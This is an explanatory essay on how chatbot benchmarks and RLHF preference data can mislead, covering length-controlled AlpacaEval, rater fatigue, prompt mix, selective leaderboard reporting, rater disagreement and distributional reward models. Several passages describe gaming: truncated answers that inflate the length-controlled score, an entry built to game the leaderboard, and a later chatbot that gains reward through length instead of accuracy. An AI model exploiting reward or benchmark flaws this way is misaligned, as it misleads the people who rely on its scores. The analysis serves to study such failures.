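AlpacaEval uses a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, in place of human raters. It compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a fixed baseline model's answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, wanted to know how often each model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit

log(p / (1 − p)) = s_m − s_b + φ × tanh(ΔL / σ_L) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × d_x.

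The first two terms are the scores of the model and the baseline. ΔL is the difference in length and σ_L is its standard deviation. The tanh function levels off, so once one answer is much longer than the other, extra words barely change the predicted probability. The last term allows some instructions to be harder for the baseline than others. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues delete the length term and average the predicted probabilities over all the instructions.

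Before the correction, the baseline model's win rate fell from 50% to 22.9% when it was told to be concise and rose to 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. After the correction, those two rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the win rate of a 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, from 15.8% to 30.2%, and the model climbed 20 places. A model based on Mistral, with answers 28% longer than the baseline's, dropped from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places.

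The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although chance could explain the difference (p = 0.07). Arena's votes had no style adjustment at the time, so they reflected people's own taste for length. The result therefore suggests that GPT-4 Turbo overvalued length compared with people, but it doesn't show that length is worthless.

Adjusting for length also gives developers a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues kept the GPT-4 answers that were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut the rest down to a few characters. The resulting set of answers won 3.7% of the time, but its length-controlled win rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to short length. Adding a penalty on large values of φ lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

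Even the corrected score depends on how long a model is told to make its answers. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's score ranged from 23% to 29% as the requested length changed. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a model can write better answers at some lengths than at others.

AlpacaEval is now out of date. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* reports that the official leaderboard has not changed since December 27, 2024. The highest length-controlled score on it, 86.46%, belongs to an entry built to show that the benchmark can be gamed. More broadly, *Style Outweighs Substance* finds that AI judges' preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

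### When the extra words are worth having

LMSYS calls length a confounder, while Dubois and colleagues call it a mediator, meaning that the model affects the verdict partly through length. A model that explains things fully writes longer answers, and some of the benefit to readers comes from the extra words. Adjusting for length removes this benefit from the score along with any bias.

Suppose model A's answers are 200 words longer than model B's and win 62% of the time, which is 0.5 in log-odds. The regression finds that each extra 100 words adds 0.4. At equal length, A's advantage would therefore be 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and A would win only 43% of the time. Two different situations could produce these numbers:

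| What the extra words contain | A's true advantage | Without adjustment | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding, worth nothing | −0.3 | 0.5 (wrong) | −0.3 (right) |
| Explanation, worth 0.4 per 100 words | 0.5 | 0.5 (right) | −0.3 (wrong) |

The raters' choices are the same in both rows, so more comparisons of this kind can't show which row is true. A is the better model if more than 37.5% of the apparent effect of length is real value, since 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.3.

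LMSYS acknowledges the problem, giving the example of a reasoning question, where setting out the steps makes an answer both longer and better. Arena warns similarly that answers with a positive tone may also be better. Yang's correction for game records also removes some of the value it is meant to measure, but Yang could restore that value using the games' results. Raters' comparisons come with no such results.

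Adjusting for loading time can remove credit for useful reasoning, even though nobody values the wait itself. Models that reason at length before answering take longer to load, and in Scale AI's data this reasoning helped on harder prompts. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh, and some of that drop may be lost credit for its reasoning.

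In other cases the adjustment is easier to defend. Scale AI found that two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, often returned plain text when accessed through OpenAI's API. Adjusting for formatting alone raised o3 from ninth to fifth in the ranking. A developer choosing a model for its content would want this adjustment, because a short instruction could probably fix the formatting.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* suggests avoiding the problem by stating the desired length in the prompt. A rater can then count an overlong answer as a failure to follow instructions. The developer supplies the standard, as with written rules for raters. The method is less useful for studying ordinary prompts, which rarely say how long the answer should be.

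### Pairs that differ in one feature

An experiment can separate the effect of padding from that of explanation. Researchers could pad an answer with 100 words that add no information and ask raters to compare the two versions. If the padded version wins 52.5% of the time, padding alone raises the log-odds of winning by 0.1. In the example above, the other 0.3 per 100 words would come from what longer answers usually contain. The right correction for A's 200 extra words would be 0.2 instead of 0.8, leaving A ahead by 0.3 with a 57% chance of winning. In 2024, LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials on length and formatting.

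Causal approaches to reward modelling use the same idea in training. Developers create pairs that differ only in a feature they consider irrelevant and label each pair a tie. The reward model then has to predict the raters' choices from other features.

For example, suppose that accurate answers in the training data are always 100 words longer than inaccurate ones, and that raters choose the accurate answer 80% of the time. The fitted weights on accuracy and on 100 words of length must add up to 1.39, but any split fits the data equally well. A penalty on large weights would split the total evenly, giving each about 0.69. If developers add pairs labeled as ties, in which the answers are equally accurate but differ in length, the best fit puts the whole 1.39 on accuracy and nothing on length.

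Dubois and colleagues describe two earlier methods, from 2023 and 2024, that work differently. Both train a reward model to predict length and reward, then separate the two so that reward is uncorrelated with length. In the example, this would be a mistake, because a score uncorrelated with length could not reward accuracy either. Edited pairs avoid this by breaking the link between length and accuracy.

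Edited pairs have less effect when raters really do favour padding. Suppose the original data contain many pairs that differ only in length, and raters' choices between them give length a weight of 0.4. Adding an equal number of artificial ties only halves that weight, to about 0.2. Developers would need many more ties, or a stronger penalty on length, to overrule the raters.

It can also be hard to change only one feature. Replacing "this drug may help" with "this drug helps" makes a medical answer sound more confident but also changes the claim. If the evidence is weak, the edit makes the answer wrong, and labelling the pair a tie would train the reward model to ignore the error. Turning a paragraph into a list may be a matter of taste in an essay but an improvement in a recipe. Someone has to decide which edits leave an answer's value unchanged, and they can't infer this from the raters'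 choices.

### The rater's fatigue and mood

A rater's condition can also distort their judgments. Fatigue that only makes raters careless lowers their β. Stress could be a more serious problem because it may change what they prefer, for example by making a comforting answer more appealing after hours of reading distressing material.

The style formula needs a different kind of term for this. The number of hours worked is the same for both answers, so it can't favour either one on its own. It can only change how much some other feature counts:

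log(p / (1 − p)) = r(A) − r(B) + κ × h × (v_A − v_B),

where h is the number of hours worked, v is how strongly each answer validates the user's feelings, and κ is the change in the appeal of validation per hour.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that validate feelings immediately and unconditionally and put off practical advice. They propose a way to look for this effect. Because many raters work for the same contractors under similar conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction, and averaging their ratings would not remove the shift.

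In one illustration, strain affects 20% of judgments and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. If the two answers are otherwise equal, raters choose the validating one in 53% of all comparisons, and its fitted reward is 0.12 higher. If the penalty for departing from the earlier model has strength τ = 0.1, ideal training would multiply that answer's odds against the other by exp(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3. A small shift in raters' choices can therefore lead to a much larger shift in the trained model's answers.

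They also calculate that if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 under shared conditions, and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the shift harder to measure but does not change its average size.

The proposed audit examines finished models, since outsiders rarely have access to raters' records. It uses 200 prompts, with 50 in each of four groups: trauma, loneliness, neutral requests for information, and cases on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. The auditor collects at least five answers to each prompt from every model. Software measures features such as how soon an answer validates the user's feelings and its ratio of validating sentences to sentences that offer advice. If strained raters caused the pattern, it should be concentrated in the prompts about distress,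 whereas general training for warmth should affect all kinds of prompt about equally.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet reported any data. Their calculations show that a shared shift in mood could survive training, but they assume the size of the shift. Most of the evidence that such workers are under strain comes from content moderation, and much less is known about people who compare chatbot answers.

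The planned pilot would use three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open model, to test whether the measurements work. It can't test how strain affects people, because GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the new comparisons used to train that model. Even a clear pattern in other models could come from deliberate design or different training data.

Directly testing the first prediction, that the taste for unconditional validation grows with exposure to distressing content, requires records of who judged what and when. A developer could also give the same pairs of answers to randomly chosen raters at the start and end of their shifts. Any difference in this randomised test would be safe to remove, because a rater's tiredness, unlike an answer's length, can't be part of the answer's quality. Ordinary records are harder to interpret, since raters who see more distressing prompts may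 choose validating answers because those prompts call for them.

### Which comparisons reach the raters

Even unbiased raters can produce a misleading ranking if they see the wrong mix of prompts. Suppose model X beats model Y 60% of the time on coding prompts and 45% of the time on everything else. Coding makes up 12.4% of the prompts on Scale AI's leaderboard. With that mix, X would win 46.9% of comparisons and rank below Y. If half the prompts were about coding, X would win 52.5% and rank above Y.

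Scale AI's comparison of reasoning and ordinary versions of Claude shows the same effect. The reasoning versions won more often on difficult prompts, but there were too few of those to give them a consistent overall advantage. The ranking therefore reflects what this group of users, 89% of whom have a college degree, tends to ask. For choosing a model for difficult work, the results on difficult prompts are more useful.

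Arena tries to correct for some of this. It limits how often very common prompts count, which removes about 10% of votes, and gives less weight to pairings that appear often. It also discards votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous. This should remove people who click at random, but depending on how Arena defines "anomalous", it could also remove someone like Ann, who is right when most people are wrong. In May 2026, the new comparisons taken from ordinary chats changed the mix again, because their prompts tend to be longer and harder.

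Selection also causes errors when developers fit a reward model to one chatbot's answers and then use it to train another. In the earlier example, accurate answers were always 100 words longer, and the reward model gave a weight of 0.69 to accuracy and 0.69 to each extra 100 words. It predicts raters' choices well on the old chatbot's answers. But if a later chatbot writes an inaccurate answer that is 300 words longer than an accurate one, the reward model scores the inaccurate answer higher by 3 × 0.69 − 0.69, or about 1.4. Raters who care only about accuracy would choose the accurate answer 80% of the time.

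Liu and colleagues explain in their survey that training itself can cause this kind of change, because it pushes the chatbot towards answers that were rare or absent in the original data. One warning sign is disagreement among several reward models fitted to the same comparisons. A model that rewards accuracy and one that rewards length may score the old answers alike but score the new ones differently. Liu and colleagues describe lowering the reward wherever the estimate is uncertain. This helps only if the models differ, and models fitted with the same penalty on large weights might all divide the credit between accuracy and length in the same way.

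Collecting the right comparisons is a better remedy. According to the survey, a comparison is most informative when the answers' features differ a lot and the result is hard to predict. Comparing a short accurate answer with an inaccurate one that is 100 words longer meets both conditions here. The fitted reward model gives each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, while raters would choose the accurate one 80% of the time. If someone has generated such answers, a program that selects comparisons by this rule would pick this pair, and the raters' choices would reveal the model's mistake.

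### Selective testing on leaderboards

Developers can also influence which results the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises Chatbot Arena for letting some companies test models privately and report only selected scores. It also criticises the site for giving unequal access to its data and removing models without notice.

Reporting the best of several scores exaggerates a model's quality even if every vote is honest. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and chance gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. Adjusting for style doesn't correct this, because the error comes from choosing the luckiest result.

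In April 2025 there was a dispute over the version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard, an experimental one that Meta had customised to appeal to human raters. The leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the public version to the site and tightened their policies.

The operators have continued to test unreleased models, and Arena, then called LMArena, counted more than 300 such tests. Since September 2025, Arena has marked scores from anonymous testing before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. New votes correct for a lucky score, because the developer did not select them, but not for a model that its developer has tuned to the tastes of Arena's voters, since the new voters will probably share those tastes.

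Scale AI promises not to share the votes behind its model rankings with outside companies. Withholding the votes makes it harder to tune a model to the users who vote, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether Scale AI's adjustments for length, formatting and loading time remove bias or something those users value.

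## When is disagreement between raters not error?

When Ann, Ben and Cal disagreed, someone had to be wrong, because each of their comparisons had one right answer. Many comparisons of chatbot answers have no single right answer. In one MultiPref example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other 53, and raters disagreed about which was better. Giving raters in the minority less weight makes sense only if they made a mistake.

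In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied disagreements between raters in the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets. Raters disagreed on 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting near-ties. The researchers read a sample of the disagreements from each dataset and noted every likely cause. Length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and a vague prompt was a cause in about a fifth of each. Errors in the answers, which one rater may miss or mind less than another, were a cause in only 14% and 24%.

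The study probably understates how much disagreement comes from carelessness. The researchers looked for causes in the prompts and answers, and almost any two answers differ in length or format. If a rater had clicked the wrong button, the researchers would probably have attributed the disagreement to one of those differences.

### Three reasons for asking raters

Whether an unusual rater should count for less depends on why the developer asked for ratings. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They can stand in for the designers (extension), supply evidence, or have a say as members of the public (authority). The evidence can be about a fact or about what the public thinks.

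| Raters' role | Example from Coyne | Grounds for giving a rater less weight |
|---|---|---|
| Standing in for the designers | Whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral | Departing from the designers' judgments |
| Evidence about a fact | Whether a medication dose is correct | Being less accurate |
| Evidence about public opinion | Whether repeating offensive words from songs is offensive | Carelessness, but not an unusual opinion |
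| Having a say | Whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election | Carelessness, but not an unusual opinion |

OpenAI's researchers said in 2022 that they were aligning their InstructGPT model to their own preferences. When they hired raters, they marked down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This is reasonable when raters stand in for the designers, but raters have to be compared with the designers rather than with each other. If most raters have misread the rules, the one who disagrees with them may be the only one who understood the rules.

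When raters supply evidence about a fact, accuracy is what matters, and an accurate rater can be outvoted, as Ann was. Relevant experience can also make a person's ratings differ from most others'. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the US to rate how harmful various requests to an AI were, and those with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings. If that experience helps people recognise harm, as Coyne suggests it can, a filter based on agreement could remove the best-informed raters.

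When ratings measure public opinion, they work like a poll. If 20% of people find an answer offensive, the correct result is 20%, and dropping the minority would change it to zero. But if a tenth of the raters choose between yes and no at random, the result rises to 23%. Removing these careless raters helps, as long as the developer identifies them by something other than their opinion.

When raters have a say in a decision, their judgments count because of who they are, so discounting an unusual view is like discounting a vote. The minority can still lose, since majority rule may be a fair way to decide. But hiring someone to rate answers doesn't give them that authority. Coyne argues that raters have it only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by their judgments.

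Mixing the roles can defeat the purpose. A developer who recruits a representative panel and then drops the members who disagree with company policy withdraws the influence it offered them. Coyne warns that developers could in this way appear to share responsibility for a chatbot's behaviour while keeping control of it. Vague instructions also mix the roles. OpenAI asked its raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which doesn't specify whose standard to apply. Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain why raters often disagree.

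Coyne's remedy is to split the judgment into separate questions. In the earlier medicine example, a pharmacist would judge only the dose, while a representative panel or the company would decide how cautious to be.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Standard RLHF pools these judgments without recording why people differ. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, including who the rater is and which criterion they applied.

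The Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their average win rate against the others when data is unlimited and every pair is equally likely to come up. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. The two are equivalent because the best-fitting scores make each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the option that wins most often gets the highest score.

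Win rates leave out how much each choice matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the benefits are as follows, and students always choose the answer that is better for them:

| Answer | Benefit to richer students (80%) | Benefit to poorer students (20%) | Average benefit | Average win rate |
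|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay advice only | 3 | 0 | 2.4 | 80% |
| Essay advice and a note on grants | 2 | 8 | 3.2 | 50% |
| Full guide to grants | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 20% |

The version with the note on grants has the highest average benefit, but the fitted rewards are about 0.97 for essay advice only, 0 for that version and −0.97 for the full guide. Training on these rewards would therefore favour leaving grants out.

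No other way of analysing the comparisons could reliably fix this. If the note were worth 3 to poorer students and the full guide 4, they would make the same choices, but essay advice alone would have the highest average benefit, at 2.4 against 2.2 and 0.8. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in general that comparisons with hidden context can't always reveal which option is best on average.

The Borda count can also pick a different winner than majority rule would. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three people prefer blue to red and red to green, while two prefer red to green and green to blue. With 2 points for each first choice and 1 for each second, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins even though most people like blue best. If green weren't an option, blue would beat red by 3 to 2. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which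 other answers the developer includes.

It can also reward dishonesty. If the three who like blue pretended to prefer green to red, the scores would be 6 for blue, 5 for green and 4 for red, and blue would win.

Pooling is safer when people differ in a more regular way. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count ranks options by average benefit if people's differences from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every option. This assumption is another version of the view that errors average out. The assumption fails in the college example because grants matter far more to some students than to others.

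People's mistakes can reveal how much they care, as in Chan and colleagues' simulations, but not enough to guarantee finding the option with the highest average benefit. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that everyone chooses by softmax and values each option between 0 and 1. If each person makes one comparison, their bound implies that no method can guarantee more than about 76% of the best possible average benefit when β is 2, or 39% when β is 5. The guarantee gets worse as β rises because people's choices become more consistent and reveal less about how much they care. Standard RLHF has a worse guarantee than the best method, especially when training penalises departures from the earlier model.

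RLHF only approximates a Borda count in practice, because developers don't compare every pair of answers equally often and a reward model scores answers using features they share. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that elections have a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot has a vast range of possible answers and changes as developers collect data.

### Estimating a distribution of scores

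Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to estimate a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, each answer has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The method fits μ and s to ordinary comparisons and doesn't need the raters' identities.

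The comparisons contain information about the spread because a divisive answer beats good answers more often, and loses to poor ones more often, than a less divisive answer with the same mean. Suppose a good answer has a mean of 2, a poor one has a mean of −2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. An answer with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 beats the good one 8% of the time and the poor one 92% of the time. If its standard deviation is 5, it beats the good one 35% of the time and the poor one 65% of the time.

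Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The criterion was hidden context because the reward models didn't receive it. The researchers then gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer higher.

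| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Matched raters' choices on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, ordinary use | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, scored by its 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distribution helped only when used cautiously, by giving each answer a score near the bottom of its range. This penalises answers that do well by one criterion and badly by the other. The method also detected that information was missing. The answers themselves explained 63% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 53% for the harmlessness data, but only 41% for the two combined.

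Zhang and colleagues found a similar benefit with individual raters. Ordinary reward models predicted almost as strong a preference for pairs that raters disagreed on as for pairs they agreed on. The team's own distributional model distinguished the two kinds of pairs better, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A distribution can flag a contested answer, but it can't recover the missing information about benefits. In the college example, the two sets of benefits produce the same comparisons and so the same estimated distributions. Caution about contested answers could even make things worse, because an answer that a few people badly need can look as divisive as one that a few people find dangerous. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore recommend that developers also examine the flagged answers.

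### Raters with no settled preference

These methods assume that raters have preferences, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they often don't. The paper cites a 1964 study of public opinion in which people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were only weakly related. It places raters' judgments on a range from no opinion, through opinions made up on the spot, to settled preferences.

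To illustrate this range, they took 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had scored the same answer twice, at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and sorted them by hand:

| Category | Example | Scores from one rater | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | A greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | 25 |
| Opinion formed on the spot | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 |
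| Failure of the rating process | An answer that only repeated the question | 47, 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good | 63, 85 | 1 |

These counts don't show how common each category is, because the sample includes only inconsistent judgments. The sorting also relied heavily on the topic. For example, all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges went into the "no opinion" category, although a careless rater could have produced the same scores.

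Ghafouri and colleagues propose several diagnostics. Asking the same question later can reveal that a rater has no opinion, rewording it can reveal that the rater made one up on the spot, and changing the order of the answers can reveal inattention. None of these would detect raters who interpret the question differently from each other. One rater could take "helpful" to mean informative and another could take it to mean emotionally supportive, and both could answer consistently.

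### What a consistency filter removes

In PluriHarms, a dataset by Li and colleagues, 100 raters each scored all 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100. Most of the prompts are deliberately borderline. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing highly inconsistent raters from this dataset flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by over 13 points.

Both figures seem to overstate the filter's effect. Compared with votes drawn from all the raters, votes from only the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts, and votes from only the less consistent half flipped 11. The 18.6% appears to combine the two, but the filter would flip only the 17, or about 11%. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves' average ratings, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Some verdicts would probably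 flip even if the developer removed a random half, since so many of the prompts are borderline.

The filter also uses a questionable measure of consistency. It divides the variance of a person's ratings across different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, by the variance expected from the same number of that person's ratings chosen at random. A high ratio counts as inconsistent, although the measure doesn't use repeated questions.

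Suppose two raters each score five prompts about self-harm, and random sets of five of each rater's ratings have an average variance of 1,000. One rater gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, for a variance of 1,000 and a ratio of 1. The other gives 90 to all five, for a ratio of 0. The filter would favour the second rater, even if the prompts ranged from a request for safety advice to a request for instructions. Li and colleagues built the dataset to cover many levels of harm, so a careful rater should often give different scores within a theme.

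The less consistent half of the raters rated prompts as less harmful on average, so removing them makes the standard stricter. If the raters were recruited so that their views would count, removing them also reduces the influence of people with more permissive views. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted the ratio, so the filter would probably not exclude any of the groups they measured. They leave open whether the filter would improve a reward model.

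### How much disagreement is carelessness?

Much of this could be carelessness, which could explain a score of 47 for an answer that only repeats the question without any theory of missing preferences. In Li and colleagues' data, raters' traits explained 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included, so carelessness could account for much of the rest. The weak link between traits and ratings also limits methods such as Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens's *NUTMEG* (2025), which uses raters' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping systematic disagreement.

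Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks. This is only a partial answer, since a rater can pass a check and still rate the next greeting carelessly. Predictions of individuals' ratings provide better evidence. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts, its predictions of that person's other 50 ratings were off by about 20 points on average. The error rose to about 25 points when they gave it the group's average ratings instead. Random carelessness can't be predicted, so some of the disagreement must be stable, although part of that stable disagreement may come from people using the scale differently.

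Repeating questions would measure carelessness more directly. Suppose raters all have the same preferences but each makes a random slip 10% of the time. Two raters will disagree on 18% of comparisons, and each will disagree with their own earlier answers just as often. If raters disagree with one another on 30% of comparisons but with themselves on only 18%, slips alone can't explain the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that this adds 5% to 10% to the cost.

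A stable answer can still be a mistake, as Ben's and Cal's were. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between passing lapses, the difficulty of an item, and a rater's stable tendencies. In one of its examples, a person without medical knowledge twice marks a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false. Repeating a question exposes lapses, but it doesn't show whether a stable disagreement comes from ignorance or from different values.

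Asking raters for their reasons can help tell error from genuine disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) counts a label as an error when the rater gave it for an invalid reason, such as misreading the instructions. By this definition, two raters can choose the same answer and only one of them be in error. Some reasons are claims that someone can check, such as "the dose is right", while others express a taste, such as finding the other answer too long. People may invent reasons after the fact, so the checkable ones are the most useful.

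Experts can then review the factual claims. A jeweller could correct a false statement about gold or silver, but has no special authority on whether 356 words is too long for advice about a necklace.
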